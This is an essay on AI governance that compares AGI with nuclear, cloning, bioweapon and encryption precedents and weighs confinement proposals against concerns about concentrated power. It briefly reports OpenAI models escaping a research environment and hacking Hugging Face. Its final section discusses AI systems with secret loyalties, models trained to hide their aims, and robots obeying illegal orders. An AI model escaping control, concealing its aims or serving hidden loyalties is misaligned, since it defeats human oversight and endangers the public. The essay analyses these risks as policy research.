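A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Kapoor and Narayanan describe enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. The plants that produce it are large enough that foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of finding them. The number of states that could build a bomb depends on how one defines the ability to do so. Germany and Japan have the necessary industry but have not used it to build one. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

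Nuclear weapons give a state protection from attack and influence over other states, but they earn no money. Most states have refrained from building them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Maintaining that restraint has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how earlier proposals to hand the technology to an international organization failed.

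Five states had already tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it was meant to limit an existing threat, whereas the treaty they propose is meant to prevent one. Nuclear weapons are therefore a precedent for confining a technology to a few states, but a poor precedent for halting its development.

#### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody has since credibly shown that they have cloned a person, so restraint has lasted almost thirty years. The inputs are not especially scarce, because much of the equipment resembles that of a fertility clinic. A small team could work unnoticed until someone compared the child's genes with those of the person cloned.

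Grace points out that countries with different cultures have all held back from cloning people and altering their genes, without explicitly coordinating. When a scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Grace thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive. But any benefit from cloning would be slow and doubtful, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, and cloning carries a high risk of miscarriage and deformity in animals. This restraint has lasted so long partly because few people badly want to break it.

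#### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and banned the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined at the start and secretly expanded its program. Its laboratories used microbes and fermentation tanks like those used to make vaccines, so an industrial state could easily obtain them. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

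The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 described the Soviet biological weapons program to the British government, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992. The Soviet government had kept the program going throughout the treaty's first sixteen years, even though its military value was uncertain, since a disease is hard to aim and slow to work. If a large program could stay hidden for so long when the reward was doubtful, governments have reason to worry about AGI, where the reward could be enormous.

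#### Strong encryption

After failing to restrict the RSA algorithm in the 1970s, the American government kept trying to control strong encryption, which it feared would hide criminals' messages from the police. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how it imposed export controls, proposed mandatory "backdoors" for reading private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. The programmer, Phil Zimmermann, had released it in 1991.

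Anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software, and nobody could see it being copied. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with RSA source code. Encryption also had large commercial value, because online shopping and banking depend on it. Court rulings and executive branch decisions undid most of the restrictions by about 2000, less than ten years after Zimmermann's release. By then the restrictions had mainly burdened companies that obeyed them.

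### Which case AGI resembles

| | Scarcity of inputs | Visibility | Payoff | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | High for large plants | Military | Over 50 years among most states |
| Human cloning | Low | Low until someone tests the child | Small and slow | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Soviet biological weapons | Low for a state | Low | Military, but uncertain | No restraint |
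| Strong encryption | Very low | Very low | Large and commercial | Under 10 years once software was public |
| AGI | High for training, low for running a copy | High for large data centers, low for what they do | Potentially enormous, both military and commercial | Unknown |

Training a frontier model is like making a bomb in that both require a scarce material that few suppliers can provide. But better code can halve the amount needed to train a model, while a bomb-maker has no such way to save enriched uranium. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, others can copy them, so restricting the model becomes much more like restricting encryption.

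A large data center is hard to hide, but its purpose is easy to disguise. AI Impacts observes that people soon recognize a nuclear power plant under construction, while a data center training an AI model can look like one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that, for this reason, AI may require more monitoring than other technologies.

AGI's payoff is its biggest difference from the technologies that people have successfully restrained. Maas finds that states and companies have been more willing to give up projects that took a long time, had an uncertain result and earned nothing along the way. Restraint was also easier if one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker in AI. A company that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft saves money, but an AI company that stops improving its models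 gives up existing income that it could use to train the next model. In the four cases above, restraint did not last when there was a large commercial payoff.

A government that stockpiles anthrax expects to control it, but the builder of a superintelligence might be among its victims, which is an important reason for restraint. Grace argues that nobody needs a treaty to be persuaded not to build a technology that would clearly ruin its builder. But leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is such a technology, and the evidence would have to reach them before someone built it.

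The consequences of failure also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure and remains useful even though nine states have nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence might not recover from a single failure, so it could hold back more states than the nuclear treaty has and still fail completely.

### Delay and permanent prevention

A permanent ban would be harder to sustain than a five-year delay because it would have to withstand many more changes of government, drops in chip prices and new discoveries. If a restriction had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, a 60 percent chance of lasting ten and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. In practice, the annual risk would probably rise as AGI became easier to build, making a long ban even less likely to last.

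Treaties do lapse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the great powers' fleets until Japan withdrew and it expired in 1936. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined these two and other arms and environmental treaties, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Most of their exit rules cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. A treaty meant to delay AGI until it was safe would also need a test for whether it had become safe.

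Precedents for permanent prevention are weak. Scher and colleagues cite a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as an example of stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer such weapons, but not to develop them. It also covers one narrow kind of laser that armies could easily do without. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes. A halt to AGI would have a better chance if specialized AI met most of the demand, as Aguirre hopes it could.

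Skeptics who concede that a delay is possible often call it too short to matter. Grace replies that even one year would give safety researchers more time, and that public opinion or relations between governments could change enough to make a longer delay possible. She compares this to early 2020, when many people changed their minds about covid within weeks. She adds that regulation and public disapproval often slow a technology by much more than a year or two.

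How useful a delay would be depends partly on when it came. Safety researchers may learn more by studying advanced models than by working before such models exist, so a later delay could be more useful. Grace finds this plausible but knows of no decisive analysis. However, waiting could also make a restriction harder to achieve, because more developers may be close to AGI by then, and it would have to hold all of them back.

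## The case for confining AGI to one project or a few states

Supporters of confinement expect somebody to build AGI and want as few developers as possible to do it. They argue that a lone developer could slow down to test its models without losing a race, and that one set of weights would be easier to guard than ten. The permitted builders would also have a reason to enforce the arrangement, since they would get AGI themselves, but everyone else would have to trust them or give in to them.

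The main designs differ in whom they would admit and how they would exclude the rest.

| Design | Who builds | Who stays outside | What would keep them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | The US government, American companies and close allies | Rivals such as China, and countries that accept a share of the benefits instead | Secrecy, a technical lead and American enforcement |
| Single world laboratory | Scientists working for the member states | All companies and national programs | A ban on large training runs elsewhere, and export controls on chips |
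| Mutual threats of sabotage | Several states, none with a decisive lead | Terrorists and pariah states | Chip controls and guarded weights |

### A US government project

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that the government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expected superintelligence by 2030. Kannegieter (2024) objected that these claims rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

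Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that the project will happen, but he also gives reasons to want it. He doubts that a private company can keep its weights from Chinese spies without help from intelligence agencies, or that competing companies would delay a training run because of an ambiguous safety test. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful military weapon. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

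The companies might keep their private owners and work for the government as Lockheed Martin does. Once the most dangerous period had passed, they would develop civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join an inner alliance, which Aschenbrenner compares to the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt to develop nuclear weapons. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on military uses of AI.

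Much of the forecast period is still ahead, but some of what he described has happened. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems, to change minds in Washington. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a model called Mythos that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describes the reaction in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026). The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank leaders, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's effort to fix the flaws Mythos had found.

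The American government has also tried coercion. In February 2026 the Department of War (formerly Defense) threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the department wanted to change the company's terms of service and eventually designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports growing oversight in the United States and China and treats full state control as an open question. So far the American government has fought over how it may use the models, but it has not merged the companies or moved their researchers to a secure site, the steps that would confine AGI to one project.

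### One laboratory for the world

"CERN for AI" refers to two different ideas. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants a similar project to centralize the training of frontier models. According to the summary of his plan in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, an international agency would monitor compute, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of compute.

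The European version would not stop anyone else from developing AGI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* offers an institutional blueprint. A companion report, *CERN for AI*, explains that such a laboratory could give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models. That would add a developer to the race. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that the laboratory would remain two or three generations behind the other developers unless they paused.

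Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest form of confinement. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud companies to block all other training runs above a set size. The paper suggests 10^24 FLOP, the limit the MIRI researchers later chose for their treaty. As under that treaty, companies could still build narrow systems, and countries that did not join could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan and adds that MAGIC would be responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere.

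MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to prove them safe before building stronger ones. If they couldn't, they would wait for a breakthrough. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and disconnected from the internet. Its scientists could go to prison for leaking secrets. Members would share what it produced, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

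Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Countries would want their own scientists in the project, but admitting more people would make secrets harder to keep. Even the safety research could be dangerous, because a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could let other developers make the largest models much more capable. The paper does not examine whether governments would agree to any of this.

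Supporters of confinement cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that even an enterprise of 130,000 people can keep a secret. The public knew nothing about the bomb, but the project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the United States offered to put nuclear technology under an international body with powers much like MAGIC's. Its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A new authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries could still use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs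 and dispose of the ones it had. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

Baruch built on an earlier American report that had suggested spreading the authority's plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. A multinational AGI project would also have to decide whether to spread its data centers among several countries.

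The Soviet government objected to the order of the steps. The United States would keep its bombs during the transition, and would always know how to make them, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its program. Soviet leaders also expected the Western majority at the United Nations to control the authority, and they refused to surrender their veto. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, but the American government would not disarm before controls existed.

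In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and Britain followed in 1952. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, since he had already started a bomb project.

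Aschenbrenner's offer has the same weakness as Baruch's, because outsiders would have to give up their projects while the United States kept its lead. China would have even less reason to accept than the Soviet Union did. The MIRI researchers estimate that the closest Chinese company is about six months behind the Americans, whereas the Soviet Union was four years behind on the atomic bomb. A joint project might be easier to negotiate before either side thinks it has AGI, because neither would have to surrender a finished weapon.

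### Threatening a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to attack an American project before it could succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that satellites could easily spot a huge desert compound full of chips. China would have reason to stop the project early, because it would be at America's mercy if the project worked and in danger too if the Americans lost control of their superintelligence.

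The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and then secretly tamper with its training data or weights. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, or bomb the data center. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that no state could count on completing a bid for dominance, and that states that understood this would not try.

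They want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might eventually inspect a site and report only whether it was developing a forbidden model. Governments could also install switches that let them jointly shut projects down.

Sabotage is meant to restrain states, while nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a license for each advanced chip, and chips would have location checks like those Aguirre proposes. States would also agree not to publish the weights of any model with expert-level virology skills. Companies would guard their weights well enough to keep a well-funded terrorist group from stealing them. The paper calls it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies and argues that trying would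 drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that as relations improve, states will jointly supervise a slow path to superintelligence and negotiate how to share its benefits.

Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, however. The paper notes that training runs often have unpredictable results, which helps hide an attack. But a government that blames a software bug for a failed run has learned nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. An open attack would send a clearer message but carry a greater risk of war. Governments may also lose their nerve. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

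A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a government would have to judge unfinished research, and a wrong judgment could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites work by David Abecassis of MIRI on how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

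### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a race defeats its own purpose if the two assumptions behind it are true. The assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

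A superintelligence that could overcome a rival's nuclear forces would threaten that rival's survival, so China or Russia might attack the project before it was finished. They might try a cyberattack or a limited strike and hope that the United States would not escalate. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but the data centers would be too large to conceal. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

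Good security stops rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but it also gives them more reason to attack.

Even if nobody attacked, the United States might lose control of the AGI it built. Only a sudden leap in ability would give one state a decisive lead, because its rivals could match slow progress. But a sudden leap would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have great power over their fellow citizens, and the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

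Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI. This is hard to reconcile with current practice, since developers train general-purpose models for ordinary customers on the same kinds of chips a superintelligence project would use.

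Their argument is strongest against a race for total dominance. They acknowledge that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even without a decisive military lead, so it could have reason to fund a national project for smaller gains. They also give the example of a government that would still race because it sees a 10 percent chance that its own project will escape control, but a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back.

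Katzke helped to draft *Superintelligence Strategy*, so the two papers' agreement that rivals would attack is not fully independent evidence.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI efforts. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the analysis as a rough research note.

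A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Governments could also restrain separate companies through regulation. Some competition is useful because companies examine each other's products and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and would reach AGI six months sooner if its companies pooled their chips. Its lead would grow to eighteen months, and it could use some of that time for safety tests. But if China pooled its own chips and also gained six months, the lead would shrink back to twelve, and both countries would reach AGI sooner. Bureaucracy could also reduce the American gain, and China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project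 to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. The weights would also be more valuable, so China might attack earlier and with more resources. Merging projects might therefore do more to stop terrorists and weaker states than to stop China. The government could also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

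Forethought opposes a single project mainly because it could concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the skill to expose its abuses and little commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, which could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rules could require the project to share its technology, but its leaders might ignore them once they were powerful enough.

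Forethought considers it "very unclear" whether centralization would be good or bad, but its best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good. It puts the risk of disaster from an AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and doubts that regulation could slow competing companies, could use the same analysis to argue for a merger.

Forethought also argues that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. For instance, a central body could train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted them and sold access. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill looks for a way to share control between countries. He believes that most of the gains depend on having a monopoly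 on AGI development and limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which member states founded to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that members' votes depended on how much they used the system and that a private company set up by the US government managed it for the first 15 years. His version would begin with a small group of democracies and give the United States 52 percent of the votes. That share might persuade the United States to join, but its partners could not outvote it on any question that needed only a simple majority.

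### Objections to nationalization

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes putting frontier companies under the Pentagon or another agency. Foreign citizens make up as much as half of the companies' research staff, and he doubts that a government project could employ them all. The Manhattan Project did rely on foreign scientists, including the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. But one of its Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born member of the British team, so bringing in allies would not remove the security problem.

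Ball also questions whether taxpayers, many of whom already dislike new data centers, would spend hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on them. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American economic output. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, so Ball has a much larger effort in mind. If the companies became contractors, as Aschenbrenner suggests, private investors could pay part of the cost.

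Those investors would still want customers. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's later argument that companies have only a few months to earn back the cost of a frontier model before competitors catch up. Ball wrote that nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) starts from the same short payback period and recommends that, if the companies fail, the government turn them into public laboratories under democratic control. The government might be able to buy a failed company cheaply, but the public would then have to pay for each new model.

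Ball's broadest objection is that a government project would lose the dynamism that the United States needs to stay ahead. He wants businesses throughout the economy to adopt frontier AI quickly. Forethought's division of labor would preserve some competition among sellers, but they would all depend on one project for their basic models. If that project chose a poor technical approach, no other Western developer could show that another approach worked better.

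Ball still recommends some oversight of the companies, through national rules on disclosing serious risks, government tests for threats to national security, and private auditors such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that nationalization would take over. Auditors could catch a developer that misrepresented its safeguards, but they would not limit the number of developers. A supporter of confinement who believes that one careless project could cause a catastrophe would still want fewer developers.

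## The case that restriction is the greater danger

With fewer AGI developers, fewer people could stop one that abused its power. Opponents of restriction make two distinct arguments about this. The first, the gatekeeper argument, is that licenses and compute limits would favor the leading companies, that those companies might come to control their regulator, and that the government would gain a tool it could abuse. The second is that a small group that had AGI to itself could dominate everyone else, whether a regulator had kept its competitors out or they had run out of money. Repealing every license would answer the gatekeeper argument, but a small group might still be the only one with AGI.

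### Who benefits from a license

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made much of the gatekeeper argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper on frontier AI regulation, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, an authority to enforce the standards, and possibly licenses.

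Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would force companies to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a narrow service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. People inside the company could still study the weights, retrain the model for new purposes and use it to build the next one. Outsiders could do none of this and would fall further behind with each generation.

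Anyone who wanted wealth or power would then try to get the full model. Some would train their own, which Howard thought might cost about $100 million. Others would steal the weights, bribe an employee, or seek a senior job at the company or its regulator. Howard thinks the members of a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, because they would decide who could build the most powerful technology.

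He fears licensing most if its supporters are right about how powerful AI will become. If they are wrong, he thinks a few companies might capture a valuable market, but says that is something "we can live with". He also predicts that the weights would leak to criminals and anyone else willing to look for them. This prediction is in tension with his main fear, because the more people obtained a stolen copy, the smaller the gap between insiders and outsiders would be.

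Howard would rather regulate the use of AI than its development. He reasons that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Under his approach, someone who harmed others with a model would be liable, and operators would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments could also secure machines that print DNA, which he considers a much smaller job than policing every computer.

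A later incident counts against that reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Howard could count the research as a use of the models, but rules on use would then have to cover research inside the developer's laboratory.

Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. That is hard to reconcile with a debate in 2026 about whether AGI already exists. Training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). The higher cost supports Howard's fear of concentration but weakens his claim that any large company could afford to train one.

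### The charge of regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulator or obtains rules that suit it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize".

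Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar charge after Anthropic reported a large AI-driven cyberattack in 2025 and a senator called for tougher regulation. He argued that companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

In August 2026, Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi discusses a bill that supporters say would impose expensive requirements on closed frontier developers and no restrictions on open models, but opponents say it would kill open source.

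An exemption protects a newcomer only until it reaches the frontier, when it would need the lawyers and security staff that its rivals already have. The effect would depend on the rule. Publishing safety tests costs little compared with a training run that costs billions, but a license that took a year to obtain could keep a newcomer out of the market.

A halt could protect the leading companies even more. Under the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, the companies with the best models on the day the treaty took effect would keep them, and nobody could legally train a competing model. Governments might then have to regulate prices or make the companies share access, as they do with other monopolies.

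Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain if regulators scrutinize open-weight models. But when LeCun accused Anthropic, he was working for Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. It is more useful to ask what a particular rule would do. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many regulations, although big chains probably find them easier to follow. However, a frontier model costs far more than a restaurant, so the AI industry would be more concentrated than the restaurant industry even without regulation.

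Officials could also use licensing to punish a company. They could delay approval for a developer whose model gave unwelcome answers about the president, and the public might never learn why. Howard also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, those companies would influence people's opinions and set the limits of acceptable speech.

Blocking a licensing law would not end this kind of pressure, though, because governments can apply it without one. The United States had no AI licensing agency in June 2026, when it briefly restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. TechCentral.ie reports that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The Department of War also didn't rely on a licensing law when it threatened Anthropic earlier that year. A licensing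 law would make such pressure easier and more routine.

### Open weights as a check on power

Defenders of open weights want to put AI beyond the control of companies and governments. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that both the US government and Anthropic had just shown that they could restrict what others do with frontier models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't revoke access or update the safeguards. Amodei considers this dangerous, but Axios reports that supporters value it because no single company can control who uses the model or how.

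Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the best models only if a few companies let them. He describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its product's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

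His model is the internet, which grew on open protocols that anyone could use without permission. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, where scientists from different institutions could work on frontier models. According to Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun supports a similar effort in which a global consortium would train a shared frontier model.

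Releasing a model spreads power less evenly than releasing an internet protocol, because running a model takes chips. Suppose one copy needs eight. A university with 16 chips could run two copies, and a company with a million chips could run 125,000. The company could do 62,500 times as much work with the same weights. Amodei gives this as a reason not to rely on open models to spread power. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. AI systems are still getting bigger, and they run in ever larger data centers.

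Open weights are still useful where a few copies are enough. A hospital can keep using a model after its developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government cuts off access. Researchers can inspect the weights for hidden flaws, and competing cloud companies can sell access to the same model at low prices. But a few copies won't match a company that uses a hundred thousand copies to do research or find weaknesses in other people's software. Someone also has to pay billions to train a model before giving it away, and Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies.

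Howard has gone further since 2023. In a June 2026 thread that Willison quotes, he discusses using AI to build better AI and says people should "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He adds that anyone who has the best model and wants to slow this process should make sure their own organization can't use that model. This is a fair test of the companies, because a company that withheld its best model from the public but kept using it for research would widen its lead.

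Releasing a model widely also gives it to dangerous people. Howard answers that most people will use AI to create and protect, so defenders will outnumber attackers. Having more defenders helps most when they can quickly repair what an attacker might exploit, as with many software flaws, and much less against a new pathogen, which could spread long before anyone had a vaccine.

Suppose ten million people downloaded a model that could help design a pathogen, and one in a million of them wanted to kill on a large scale. Ten people would then have the motive and some of the means. A company running the model on its own servers might notice them and cut them off, but nobody could take back the downloaded files. The ten would still need a laboratory and materials, so Howard would put controls on those.

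Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily favor defenders, but he says he doesn't support banning them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he prefers narrower policies, including tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments. The case for openness is strong for models that can't help anyone cause mass casualties. If a government allowed the open release of a model that can, it would reduce the risk of tyranny but increase the risk of mass murder, and it might be unable to undo a mistake in either direction.

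### Why rulers need other people

Power could become concentrated even if governments imposed no restrictions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The paper concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it describes the AI of April 2025 as far less capable.

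Today a ruler depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Employees can expose a plot, and workers can strike. Even a dictator has to keep the army's support. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies.

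A leader could stop depending on other people's cooperation by replacing them with AI systems that obey only the leader. This could happen without a plan for a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

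An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. They expect secret loyalties to become easier to create once AI systems do most AI research, since fewer people would be watching.

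A few people might also have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, a company four months ahead would have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Executives could demand unrestricted access to the best models, and might no longer need the researchers who also have access today.

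The number of AI workers could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 FLOP per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, but even one million is 200 times the roughly 5,000 technical staff at today's top AI companies.

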